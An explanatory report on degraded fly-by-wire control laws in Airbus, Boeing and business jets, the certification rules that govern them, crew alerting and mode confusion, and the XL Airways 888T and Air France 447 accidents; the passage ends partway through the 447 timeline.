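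Bartley describes handling in the 777's secondary and direct modes as closely similar. SKYbrary notes that in secondary mode the elevators and rudder are more sensitive than usual at some speeds, and yaw damping, which reduces side-to-side swinging, no longer works fully. The 777 pilot therefore has three modes but mostly two ways of handling the aircraft. After losing air data, an A330 can still fly a load factor law in pitch, while a 777 handles much as it does in direct mode. On the 777, the cue of having to pull harder at low speed then probably comes from the airframe instead of from C\*U.

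Boeing's protections act through the pilot's controls. A 777 pilot in *B777 pitch control* describes banking steeply to avoid another aircraft and feeling the wheel push back firmly, without needing to look at the instruments. Secondary mode removes this push. But because pilots could always overpower it, Boeing crews have less reason to learn manoeuvres that rely on the computers to keep the aircraft within its limits, such as pulling the stick fully back in an Airbus.

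A 777 crew can also select direct mode with a switch on the overhead panel. The Lufthansa crew near Pamplona had no such switch and had to work out which air data references to disconnect.

Boeing intended the 787 to handle like the 777, especially in pitch, but improved the function that applies rudder when an engine fails. According to the engineer in *B777 pitch control*, the 777's version relies on engine data that the same failure may destroy, so pilots also have to practise without the function. The 787's version relies more on inertial sensors, so pilots no longer need that extra training for an engine failure at take-off.

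### Many steps or few?

Embraer's Praetor business jets, and the Legacy 450 and 500 they were developed from, have only normal and direct modes. AOPA reports that reverting to direct mode removes autotrim, the autopilot and envelope protection together, and that the aircraft becomes "a handful to fly". As on the 777, pilots can select direct mode with a switch. Dassault's Falcon 7X business jet has four levels: normal, alternate, direct and a backup that uses only pitch trim and the rudder.

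One reason to have several steps is that the functions of normal law need different information. Briere and colleagues write that a control law with full authority over the surfaces must use information from at least two independent sources that agree. The accelerometers and gyroscopes may still meet that condition when the angle-of-attack probes no longer do. An aircraft with only two laws may then have to give up a pitch law that still works. If direct law had been the only alternative, the crew near Pamplona would not have got their autopilot back and would have had to fly and trim the aircraft by hand to Munich.

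Intermediate laws also help the pilot at the moment of reversion. BEA points out that an A330 in alternate 2 law practically holds level flight by itself, even in turbulence, so the pilot can concentrate on keeping the wings level. In direct law, a surprised pilot at 35,000 feet would have to control pitch and roll at the same time.

Pilots have to learn, recognise and remember each extra control law, perhaps years after training. With two laws, a pilot who knows that the aircraft is no longer in normal law also knows that it has no protections. On the A330, to know which protections remain, the pilot has to know which kind of alternate law is active and sometimes what caused it. BEA found the consequences complicated to identify, partly because the crew message "PROT LOST" appears even though the load factor protection remains.

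A mixed law can also require different habits in each axis. In alternate 2 law, the pilot should make frequent small corrections in roll but almost none in pitch. One of several BEA hypotheses is that difficulty in combining the two contributed to the strong nose-up inputs on flight 447.

This reasoning is based on design and a few accidents, which cannot show whether crews do better with two laws or four. Still, the number of laws seems to matter less than which functions disappear together. Alternate law holds the flight path and trims the aircraft, as normal law does, but may no longer prevent a stall that can result from doing so. A designer could remove path-holding together with the protection, as Boeing appears to do when air data fail, or keep path-holding and add a low-speed cue that works without airspeed. Removing path-holding gives the pilot more work straight after the failure.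 The low-speed cue depends on a measurement such as angle of attack, and the probes that provide it can also freeze.

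## What must a degraded mode be able to do before regulators accept it?

Regulators consider how likely each failure is and how well the aircraft would fly after it. They leave manufacturers to decide how many control laws to build and which functions should be lost together. The aircraft must remain nearly as easy to fly after a failure that crews will meet fairly often, but it may be hard to fly after a very rare one, provided an ordinary crew can still land it.

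### How often each kind of failure may happen

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards applies to almost every system on a large aircraft. The FAA revised it in August 2024, and its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) gives the new text and the reasons for the changes. The section sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum frequency for each class. It states these frequencies in words, which engineers in the United States and Europe conventionally translate into the figures in the last column.

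| Class | Effect | Permitted frequency | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or significantly more work for the crew | Remote: several times in the service of a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
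| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: never expected in the life of the whole fleet, and never from a single failure | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The European specification, CS-25, takes the same approach. EASA had adopted most of these changes by January 2020, and the FAA followed its wording where it could so that manufacturers would not have to meet two standards. Some differences remain, including in how manufacturers calculate the loads on the structure after a system failure. The FAA requires them to consider any single failure, however unlikely, while CS-25 lets them leave out failures shown to be extremely improbable.

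A permitted failure can still be common across a large fleet. Suppose a reversion happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft that could suffer it fly 30 million hours a year between them:

30,000,000 hours ÷ 100,000 hours per reversion = 300 reversions a year

That is almost six a week. If hazardous and catastrophic failures occurred at their limits, this fleet would have three hazardous failures a year and a catastrophic one about every 33 years. But a pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 30 years has only about a one in five chance of ever experiencing the reversion. The fleet and the pilot are invented, but the calculation shows how an event can be routine for the industry and still be new to almost every crew that experiences it.

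A simpler law is also useless if the computer that runs it has already failed without anyone noticing. The 2024 revision limits these hidden, or latent, failures. If a catastrophe would take two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than a flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. For example, if a standby computer fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours, the probability that it has failed just before a test is 100 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 1,000. If they test it every 1,000 hours, the probability is ten times the limit. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep standby computers powered and monitored, as Airbus does.

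### Continued safe flight and landing

Section 25.671 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the general rule on flight controls, sets the basic test for a degraded mode. The aircraft must be capable of "continued safe flight and landing" after any single failure in the flight controls, and after any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. Probable malfunctions must have only minor effects that the pilot can readily counteract. The FAA proposed deleting the provisions on single and combined failures because section 25.1309 already covers them, but it kept them after objections from Boeing, Airbus, the Brazilian and Canadian regulators and others. Paragraph (f) requires an alert when a change of mode significantly affects handling.

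Manufacturers must also assume that a control surface or a pilot's control can jam in any position it normally reaches. They cannot dismiss jams as too rare to consider. The FAA's *Control Systems*, draft guidance that accompanied the proposed rule in December 2022, gives an in-service rate of one jam per one million to ten million flight hours.

The draft defines continued safe flight and landing as the ability to keep the aircraft under control and land it at an airport "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". It also lists what the aircraft must still be able to do after the failure:

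- hold a steady turn at 30 degrees of bank in either direction
- roll from 30 degrees of bank one way to 30 degrees the other way within 11 seconds
- push over to 0.8 g and pull up to 1.3 g
- flare for landing, with the wings level, in a crosswind of up to 10 knots

These demands are modest compared with normal law, in which an Airbus pilot can pull about 2.5 g, almost twice as much. The degraded aircraft must be able to make gentle turns and land in fair weather, but it need not be able to dodge another aircraft. The draft also limits what may happen just after the failure. For example, the aircraft must not roll past 90 degrees of bank or break an essential part of its structure.

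Normal law limits the loads on the structure, so a new section, 25.302, requires manufacturers to show that the aircraft is strong enough when such functions fail. The required margin again depends on probability, which is the failure rate multiplied by the average time the aircraft then spends in the failed state. If a failure happens more than once in 1,000 hours, the structure needs the full margin of 1.5 times the load. The margin may be lower after a rarer failure, but the aircraft must notify the crew if it is below 1.25.

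Some aircraft meet the normal handling requirements only with the help of a computer. For these, section 25.672 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970), adds conditions. The pilot must get a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if unnoticed, and must be able to counter the failure at first by either switching off the faulty system or moving the controls in the usual direction. After any single failure, the aircraft must be safely controllable at the worst speed and altitude for that failure. It needs to meet the full control and manoeuvring requirements only within a smaller, practical range of speeds and altitudes, which the manufacturer describes in the flight manual.

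The FAA did not change this section of the regulations in 2024, so its wording still predates digital flight controls and fits them imperfectly. For example, it sets no time limit for finding the faulty part. Near Pamplona, the Lufthansa crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick, but they needed more than forty minutes to identify which air data reference to switch off.

### How test pilots grade handling

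Whether an aircraft is "safely controllable" is a judgement, and regulators need test pilots to make it consistently. The usual tool is the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published in 1969. A test pilot flies a defined task, such as holding an altitude within a set margin, and answers up to three questions. Is the aircraft controllable? If it is, can the pilot do the task adequately with a tolerable workload? If so, is the handling satisfactory without improvement? The answers narrow the rating to a band, and the pilot chooses a number within it based on how hard it was to compensate for the aircraft's faults. A rating of 1 is excellent, and 10 means the pilot would lose control at some point in the task.

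The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) reduces the scale to three grades and lists the equivalent levels in US military standards.

| FAA grade | Meaning | Cooper-Harper | Military level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | The pilot meets the full performance criteria with routine effort | 1–3 | 1 |
| Adequate | The crew can continue and land safely, but with more effort and perhaps less precision | 4–6 | 2 |
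| Controllable | Not good enough to continue and land, but the pilot can get back to a safe condition or to a mode that is at least adequate | 7–8 | 3 |

The military levels describe how well a pilot can perform a mission, while the FAA's grades describe whether the crew can continue the flight and land. The FAA therefore allows an aircraft to be merely "controllable" only for a short time. If a reversion leaves it in that state, the crew must have a way to get out of it, such as slowing down, leaving the turbulence or selecting another mode. The FAA's table does not include ratings of 9 and 10.

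Canada's regulator wanted to include this kind of grading in the failure classes. It proposed classing a failure as major if the pilot needed "considerable" compensation to keep control, and as hazardous if the pilot needed "intense" compensation, the words the Cooper-Harper scale uses for ratings 8 and 9. The FAA declined, replying that its definitions already covered crew workload and matched the European ones.

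### The Handling Qualities Rating Method

The flight test guide also explains how good the handling must be after a particular failure. The FAA developed its Handling Qualities Rating Method because many of the older stability requirements did not suit aircraft whose computers shape the way they fly. The method combines three probabilities:

- Xc, the probability of the flight control failure
- Xe, the probability of being in a given part of the flight envelope: 1 for the normal envelope, 10⁻³ for the operational envelope, where warnings begin, and 10⁻⁵ for the limit envelope, at the edge of what the design or the protections allow
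- Xa, the probability of the turbulence: 1 for light, 10⁻³ for moderate and 10⁻⁵ for severe

With the flaps up, the normal envelope runs from 0.8 g to 1.3 g, the same range that the draft guidance requires after a failure. The limit envelope extends to 2.5 g.

The manufacturer first multiplies all three probabilities and excludes any case with a product below 10⁻⁹. For each remaining case, it multiplies Xc by Xe. The flight condition counts as probable if the result is at least 10⁻⁵ and improbable otherwise. The table gives the minimum grade for the normal, operational and limit envelopes, in that order, with S for satisfactory, A for adequate and C for controllable.

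| Turbulence | Probable condition | Improbable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Light | S, S, A | A, A, C |
| Moderate | A, C, C | C, C, none |
| Severe | C, C, C | C, none, none |

In a hypothetical example, one reversion happens once in 10,000 flight hours (Xc = 10⁻⁴) and another once in a million (Xc = 10⁻⁶). In the normal envelope (Xe = 1) and light turbulence (Xa = 1), the more common reversion is a probable condition and needs satisfactory handling, while the rarer one is improbable and needs only adequate handling.

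| Flight envelope and turbulence | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, light | Satisfactory | Adequate |
| Normal, moderate | Adequate | Controllable |
| Normal, severe | Controllable | No minimum |
| Operational, light | Adequate | Adequate |
| Limit, light | Controllable | No minimum |

All other combinations fall below 10⁻⁹ for both failures. Test pilots would then fly suitable tasks in the degraded mode and compare their ratings with these minimums. The guide suggests precision landings, escapes from wind shear, recoveries from upsets, and releasing the controls in a 40-degree bank to see what the aircraft does by itself.

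Multiplying the probabilities works only if the events are independent, and after a reversion they often are not. An aircraft that has lost envelope protection is more likely to stray into the operational and limit envelopes. The FAA tells manufacturers to raise Xe when a failure removes warnings or reduces stability. If the aircraft enters the operational envelope one time in ten after the more common reversion, instead of one in 1,000, Xc × Xe rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and the condition becomes probable. Handling there must then be satisfactory in light turbulence instead of adequate. It must also be at least controllable in moderate turbulence, which the manufacturer could previously ignore in this part of the envelope.

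The weather can also cause the failure. Ice crystals that block airspeed probes are common near storms, where the air is often rough. If half of the once-in-a-million reversions happened in moderate turbulence, the probability of both would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the method's standard figures give. The guide's examples of linked events include gusts and wind shear that push an aircraft out of its normal envelope, but not weather that disables the sensors. A manufacturer using the standard figures could therefore accept a mode that is barely controllable in the conditions that tend to trigger it.

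### How fast, and how correctly, will the pilot respond?

All of these requirements depend on what the pilot does in the first few seconds. The FAA's draft guidance on control systems calculates the delay before the pilot acts as

delay = recognition + reaction + time to operate any disconnect

Recognizing a failure should normally take the pilot at least one second. Reacting takes at least one more second if the pilot is flying by hand, or three more if the autopilot is flying above 1,000 feet. A manufacturer can therefore assume that the pilot will start to correct a failure in cruise four seconds after it happens if the autopilot is flying, or two seconds after if the pilot is flying by hand.

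The flight test guide applies similar delays to autopilot failures. In cruise, the test pilot recognises the fault and waits three seconds before acting, to imitate an airline pilot. The aircraft should stay between 0 g and 2 g throughout the fault and the recovery.

Delaying a test pilot's response to a failure does not reproduce the confusion an airline crew may experience. Test pilots know that a failure is coming, and usually which one, and they have studied the procedure. An airline crew may be eating, talking to a controller or flying at night when several alarms go off at once. They have to work out what has happened before they can choose a response, and they may choose wrongly. A longer delay can represent a late correction, but not a pilot who pulls back when they should push forward. Experiments on surprise, described in a later section, suggest how much this matters.

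The Boeing 737 MAX showed that assumptions about how crews will respond to a failure can be wrong. It is not a full fly-by-wire aircraft, but its MCAS software could tilt the stabiliser to push the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated the software repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it expected crews to recognise the movement and stop it with the trim controls. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the other alerts that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would set off, so the test pilots faced a simpler problem than the airline crews did.

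The choice of class mattered because it determined how reliable the system had to be. A failure is major if it significantly increases the crew's workload, but hazardous if the crew can no longer be relied on to do their work properly. The conventional limit on how often a hazardous failure may occur is 100 times stricter than the limit for a major one. An optimistic view of pilots therefore makes a degraded mode look easier to handle and also raises the permitted failure rate.

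The accidents led Congress to pass a certification reform law in December 2020, requiring the FAA to revise its safety assessments and pay more attention to human factors. The 2024 rule requires aircraft to inform crews of unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and designs that minimise crew errors. But its main proposals go back to industry working groups that finished by 2010, and the FAA lists it as a response to four NTSB recommendations issued between 1999 and 2014. The rule's text contains no pilot response times and does not require tests with unprepared crews. The draft guidance with the fixed delays appeared more than three years after regulators grounded the MAX.

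Later updates to the flight test guide don't address the question either. According to a draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, a September 2025 change covered crosswinds, tailwinds and stalls near the ground. The draft itself adds guidance on vibration.

Tests alone could hardly establish how often crews respond correctly. If one crew in 1,000 lost control during the 300 reversions a year in the earlier example, there would be an accident about every three years, or one in 100 million flight hours. That is ten times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could lose control, and a manufacturer would need about 30,000 surprise tests without a loss of control to be 95% confident of this. The rules do not require such a calculation, because they set limits for system failures,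 and human errors are not failures under the FAA's draft guidance. The best evidence on how real crews respond therefore comes from accidents and incidents in service, and from simulator studies in which airline pilots do not know what is about to fail.

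## How does the crew learn that protections have gone?

When a reversion occurs, the crew hears a chime and sees an amber light, a text message and changes on the flight displays. These signals, called annunciation, make it fairly easy to notice that something has failed. Working out which protections have gone and what to do differently is harder, especially if the aircraft still handles much as it did before.

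The FAA's final guidance on flight control failures, *AC 25.671-1*, keeps the draft's response times. Under this guidance, the pilot is expected to recognise a failure either from the aircraft's behaviour or from a reliable alert. After a change to alternate law, a pilot in level flight depends mostly on the alert.

### What the displays show

In an A320 or A330, each pilot has a primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude. In normal law, small green marks on it show the pitch and bank limits that the computers will enforce. When the aircraft loses these protections, amber crosses replace the marks. In normal law, the speed scale marks the speed at which angle-of-attack protection begins and the lowest speed it allows. In alternate law, the scale shows only the speed at which the stall warning will sound, if the aircraft still has the data to calculate it.

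A central screen, the ECAM, lists failures and the steps to take. After a reversion to alternate law, it displays ALTN LAW and PROT LOST in amber, a single chime sounds, and a Master Caution light comes on in front of each pilot. A BEA incident report describes the same light and chime when automatic thrust disconnects, a more ordinary event, so pilots cannot identify a reversion from the light and chime alone. In direct law, the primary flight display also shows USE MAN PITCH TRIM in amber, an instruction to turn the trim wheel.

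The Boeing 777 displays an amber FLIGHT CONTROL MODE message in secondary mode and PRI FLIGHT COMPUTERS in direct mode, with a beep. If the autopilot was engaged, the crew also gets the more urgent warning that it has disconnected. The 777 needs no equivalent of Airbus's amber crosses because its normal mode has no hard limits to mark.

| Cue | Does it identify the mode? | The cause? | The action? |
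|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus chime and Master Caution light | No | No | Only to look at the ECAM |
| ALTN LAW, PROT LOST | Yes, but not which version of alternate law | No | Only in any steps listed with it |
| Amber crosses | Only that limits have gone | No | No |
| USE MAN PITCH TRIM | By implication: direct law | No | Yes, but not which way or how far to trim |
| FLIGHT CONTROL MODE (777) | By convention: secondary mode | No | In the checklist |
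| PRI FLIGHT COMPUTERS (777) | By implication: direct mode | Partly | In the checklist |

The cause of a reversion often appears in separate messages, as on the Northwest A320 that displayed elevator faults before it changed to alternate law. In the first few seconds, the pilot needs to know the consequence more than the cause. According to human factors guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013), an alert should name the general system, the part affected and the nature of the problem, and should lead the crew to the right checklist. The Airbus message fits this format, but a pilot who reads it still has to remember that the aircraft can now stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, BEA found after the flight 447 accident that training did not focus enough on identifying the type of reversion and the protection that remained.

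### Mode confusion

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. A simple machine changes mode only when its operator changes it, but cockpit automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears a limit, or when the other pilot presses a button. A pilot who misses the change may then do something that suits only the old mode.

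The definition of mode confusion in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) also covers crews who know which mode is active but misunderstand how it behaves. After a reversion, a pilot can miss the message, or can read ALTN LAW and still expect the computers to prevent a stall.

Rosenkrans gives several examples from autopilots and flight directors, which display guidance for the pilot to follow. In 1992 an A320 crashed in France after the crew unintentionally commanded a very steep descent, believing the autopilot was in another vertical mode. In 2007, turbulence from another aircraft changed the roll mode of a Boeing 737's flight director. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course. The 737 incident resembles a reversion because an outside disturbance changed the mode without any action by the crew.

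Experiments suggest that pilots often miss mode changes even when the display announces them. In a simulator study reported in 1995, researchers changed the vertical mode without a command from the pilots. The display announced every change in the normal way, but 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended path. Boeing researchers wrote in 2004 that pilots fail to detect 30–40% of autopilot mode changes, although a green box briefly highlights each one.

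In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported on a study that tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew a one-hour simulator scenario. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic measurements much more than the mode displays. They often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. Sometimes they noticed a change but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it, and that pilots can also know things they have not looked at directly. It recommends adding other measures, such as asking pilots what they knew and recording their control inputs.

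All these findings concern autopilot and flight guidance modes. A typical airliner has about 25 of these modes, which change routinely and usually without a sound. Control laws rarely change, and when they do, a chime and a light alert the crew. Pilots therefore probably miss far fewer than 30–40% of reversions. The finding about understanding may apply better to control laws, since pilots get little practice in working out the consequences of a message they rarely see. Studies that measure this for control laws are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. A useful one would give crews a surprise reversion and then ask which protections they still had.

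### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

The crew of flight 888T lost stall protection without any direct alert. They then lost autotrim, and nobody acted on the message that followed.

XL Airways Germany was returning an A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease. On 27 November 2008, two XL Airways pilots took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to check the aircraft's systems. An Air New Zealand pilot sat in the cockpit with them, and four other people were on board.

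Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, according to BEA's final report, quoted in Albright (2016). Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise, leaving both vanes stuck at about 4 degrees. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that heaters warm the vanes on the outside of the aircraft but not the inside of the sensors.

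The only hint that stall protection was not working was a CHECK GW message on a flight-planning screen, which the crew did not notice. The message meant that two estimates of the aircraft's weight disagreed, one of them based on angle of attack. For about 39 minutes, apart from a short test of alternate law, the aircraft was in normal law without working stall protection.

One of the planned checks was to slow down until that protection activated. Air New Zealand had adapted the checks from an Airbus manual for test crews, which specifies 14,000 feet for this check. The XL Airways pilots had no specific training for such a flight, and the Air New Zealand pilot had practised the checks only in a simulator. An air traffic controller refused their request for manoeuvres because these were not in the flight plan, so the crew fitted the checks in where they could. The captain suggested postponing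 or skipping the low-speed check, but then began it during the approach to Perpignan and levelled off at 3,000 feet.

The pilots waited for a protection that could not activate, and their speed scales gave them no reason to stop. To mark the speed at which a protection will act, the computers use the present speed and angle of attack. In simplified form,

V_limit = V √(α / α_limit)

where V is the airspeed, α is the measured angle of attack and α_limit is the angle at which the protection acts. Both angles are counted from the angle at which the wing produces no lift. Normally α rises as V falls, so V_limit stays about the same. With α frozen, V_limit is a fixed fraction of V. If that fraction were 0.6, the mark would be at 82 knots when the aircraft was flying at 136, and at 59 knots when it had slowed to 99. The aircraft could never reach it. BEA found that the displayed limits were indeed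 too low and proportional to airspeed. The programme of checks listed the correct minimum speeds, but nobody read them out.

The frozen sensors also affected the trim. Because the angle-of-attack protection never activated, the autotrim kept tilting the stabiliser to its nose-up limit.

| Seconds from the first stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| −35 | Level at 3,000 feet and 136 knots; stabiliser at 4.4 degrees nose-up |
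| 0 | Stall warning at 99 knots; stabiliser at its stop, 11.2 degrees nose-up; the captain soon applies full thrust and pushes the stick forward |
| 10 | Normal law changes to direct law, with the aircraft banked 50 degrees |
| 14 | Stall warning stops; elevators fully nose-down |
| 15 | Wings almost level, speed 138 knots; the captain releases the forward pressure |
| 18 | The nose begins to rise, and the captain pushes fully forward again |
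| 31 | Second stall warning |
| 35 | Nose 52 degrees up; change to abnormal attitudes law |
| 39 | Highest point, 3,788 feet, at less than 40 knots |
| 62 | Recording ends at 340 feet and 263 knots |

The aircraft hit the sea, killing all seven people.

According to BEA, the captain first responded with the standard technique for an approaching stall. But the aircraft was rolling and pitching so much that its airspeed readings diverged. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the computers treated this as a failure of all three air data units and changed to direct law. Autotrim would normally have moved the stabiliser back as the captain pushed forward, but in direct law a pilot had to turn the trim wheel. Reducing thrust would also have helped, because the engines hang below the wings and push the nose up. The captain never touched the wheel and made no lasting reduction in thrust. With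 the stabiliser at its stop and the engines at full power, the elevators could not keep the nose down.

The stall warning was sounding when the law changed and may have masked the chime. But the warning then stopped for 17 seconds, and USE MAN PITCH TRIM should have remained visible on both pilots' displays. The crew had switched to alternate law and back about seven minutes earlier, so they had recently seen what a change of law looks like. They still had to connect a short amber message with a stabiliser they had not moved themselves, and the message would have been the same if the stabiliser had been in the right position.

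This is only weak evidence against the message, because a better one might also have failed in a stall at 3,000 feet. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists BEA's contributing factors, which include the low height and the crew's failure to identify the stabiliser's position. BEA recommended that EASA study how to improve either the certification standards for warnings during reversions or crew training in identifying them.

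### What the rules require

Regulators first dealt with mode displays through special conditions, which are extra requirements for an aircraft whose design the general rules do not cover. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Bombardier CSeries, now the Airbus A220, require a way to indicate any mode that significantly changes or degrades normal handling or operation. The FAA explained that some mode changes matter without meriting a conventional failure warning.

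Section 25.671(f) made this a general US requirement in 2024, after Europe had adopted its own version. The 2014 conditions require the aircraft to "indicate" the mode, which a steady label might do. Section 25.671(f) requires "appropriate flightcrew alerting" whenever the aircraft enters such a mode, which puts more emphasis on telling the crew when the change happens. The FAA took the wording from the European rule at the request of the Brazilian and Canadian regulators. Its guidance still lets manufacturers indicate the mode by means other than conventional alerts.

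According to the same guidance, the loss of a protection needs an alert if it significantly degrades normal handling or operational characteristics. Manufacturers therefore have to judge whether a mode like alternate law needs one, since the aircraft handles almost normally in it until close to a stall. The requirement also applies only when the mode changes, so it would not have helped the crew of flight 888T during the 39 minutes their aircraft was in normal law with frozen sensors.

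Another new paragraph, 25.671(e), requires the aircraft to indicate when a primary control is near the limit of its authority. The FAA added it because fly-by-wire pilots have no direct feel for the control surfaces. On flight 888T, an alert that the elevators had reached their limit might have drawn the crew's attention to the stabiliser. But the guidance accepts the position of the pilot's control as an indication if the manufacturer shows that it works, and the captain's stick was already fully forward.

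A separate rule, 25.1322, ranks alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate action, a caution requires immediate awareness and later action, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps later action. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) updated the American rule, and Europe followed in 2011. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* specifies red for warnings, amber or yellow for cautions, and any colour except red or green for advisories. Time-critical warnings, such as stall warnings, have the highest priority and normally repeat until the danger ends, according to the Department of Transportation. The American and European texts match, but EASA notes that authorities interpret them in significantly different ways.

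Airbus treats a reversion to alternate or direct law as a caution. This suits a crew in steady cruise, who have time to read the message and trim. The crew of flight 888T had to trim within seconds to recover safely from a stall, but the prompt to do so was the same amber message, ranked below the stall warning.

### Would more alerts help?

Pilots who hear too many unnecessary alerts learn to disregard them. The 2014 special conditions therefore call for a balance between awareness and nuisance. For autopilot modes, the main problem is repetition. If the mode changed 30 times on a two-hour flight, a chime for each change would sound 15 times an hour. A chime for a reversion that happens once in 100,000 hours would sound 1.5 million times less often, so pilots would be unlikely to learn to disregard it.

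A reversion can be hard to notice because other alerts may arrive at the same time, such as those for the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, and perhaps a stall warning. Another chime would probably add little, since crews may not respond to even the most urgent alert in these conditions. AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reported that the crew of flight 447 did not react to a stall warning that sounded more than 70 times.

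A missing warning can do more harm, but the aircraft can only announce a fault it has detected. On flight 888T, the computers had in effect detected the frozen sensors when the two weight estimates disagreed, but the message they displayed was about weight. A more prominent message might have stopped the low-speed check. It would also have caused more false alarms, because an incorrect take-off weight can produce the same disagreement.

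Clearer wording seems more promising than extra alerts. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design for a new autopilot interface. It has only seven modes and uses labels such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN to describe what the aircraft will do. A similar approach to control laws might replace ALTN LAW with a message that the aircraft can stall, and USE MAN PITCH TRIM with an instruction to trim nose-down when the stabiliser is at its nose-up stop. That instruction would rely on the stabiliser's measured position, which does not come from the air data probes.

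An aircraft could also warn the crew before it reverts. FAA guidance from 2006 recommends such a warning for autopilots in some situations, so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself. A similar alert could warn a crew that one more sensor failure would remove their stall protection. This would help when sensors fail one at a time, but ice crystals can block several airspeed probes within seconds.

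## What happened on Air France 447?

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The co-pilot at the controls pulled it into a steep climb and then a stall, which lasted until the aircraft hit the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died. The ice had made the airspeed readings wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and control surfaces responded normally to the crew throughout.

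Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres below the surface. The flight recorder data had survived, and BEA based its account mainly on it. But the recorders had not stored the airspeed on the right-hand display, which the pilot flying was using, or the exact guidance from the flight directors, so investigators could only partly reconstruct what that pilot saw.

### Ice crystals and false airspeeds

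A pitot probe is a small tube that points into the airflow. It measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure caused by the aircraft's motion. Other sensors on the fuselage measure the surrounding pressure alone, called static pressure. The air data computers work out the Mach number from the ratio of the two:

M = √(5 [(p_total / p_static)^(2/7) − 1])

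Total pressure is about 1.52 times static pressure at Mach 0.8 and about 1.06 times at Mach 0.3. A blockage that lowers the measured total pressure by only 30% therefore makes an aircraft flying at Mach 0.8 appear to be flying at Mach 0.3. BEA gives an example of how the other readings change on an A330-200 at 35,000 feet.

| Reading | Real value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
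| Airspeed shown to the pilot | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed (speed through the air) | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The computers calculate the wind by comparing true airspeed with ground speed, which is 431 knots here. If true airspeed were only 182 knots, the aircraft would need a 249-knot tailwind to reach that ground speed. The altitude changes because the static sensors on this model read slightly high in cruise, and the correction for that error depends on Mach number.

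Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, so no ice builds up there. Some enter the tube, where they pile up if they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear the water. The probe works again once fewer crystals arrive, usually after a minute or two.

The certification standard for icing covered supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet. Airbus's own specification was stricter and included ice crystals. The probes on flight 447 met both standards. But no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might face at cruising altitude, and scientists knew little about the size and density of ice crystals there.

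Airbus learned of 16 incidents on A330s and A340s between February 2005 and March 2009 in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes. Nine happened in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase. It classed the failure as major, on the principle that crews would be trained in a procedure for it. EASA agreed, and on 30 March 2009 it wrote that airlines did not have to change their probes. Air France had decided to install a newer model anyway. It modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

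### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain left the cockpit for a planned rest at about 2:02 UTC, as the aircraft approached a band of storms near the equator. Two co-pilots remained. The one in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 flight hours and the one in the left seat had 6,547, but the captain had implicitly chosen the less experienced pilot as deputy. The pilot flying had been uneasy about the weather and had repeatedly suggested climbing out of the cloud, although the warm air limited how high the aircraft could go. At about 2:08, the crew turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid storms on the radar, and reduced the target speed to Mach 0.8.

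| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | Autopilot disconnects; normal law changes to alternate 2B; the aircraft rolls right |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | Brief stall warning; automatic thrust disconnects |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The left-seat pilot calls out the loss of the speeds, then alternate law |
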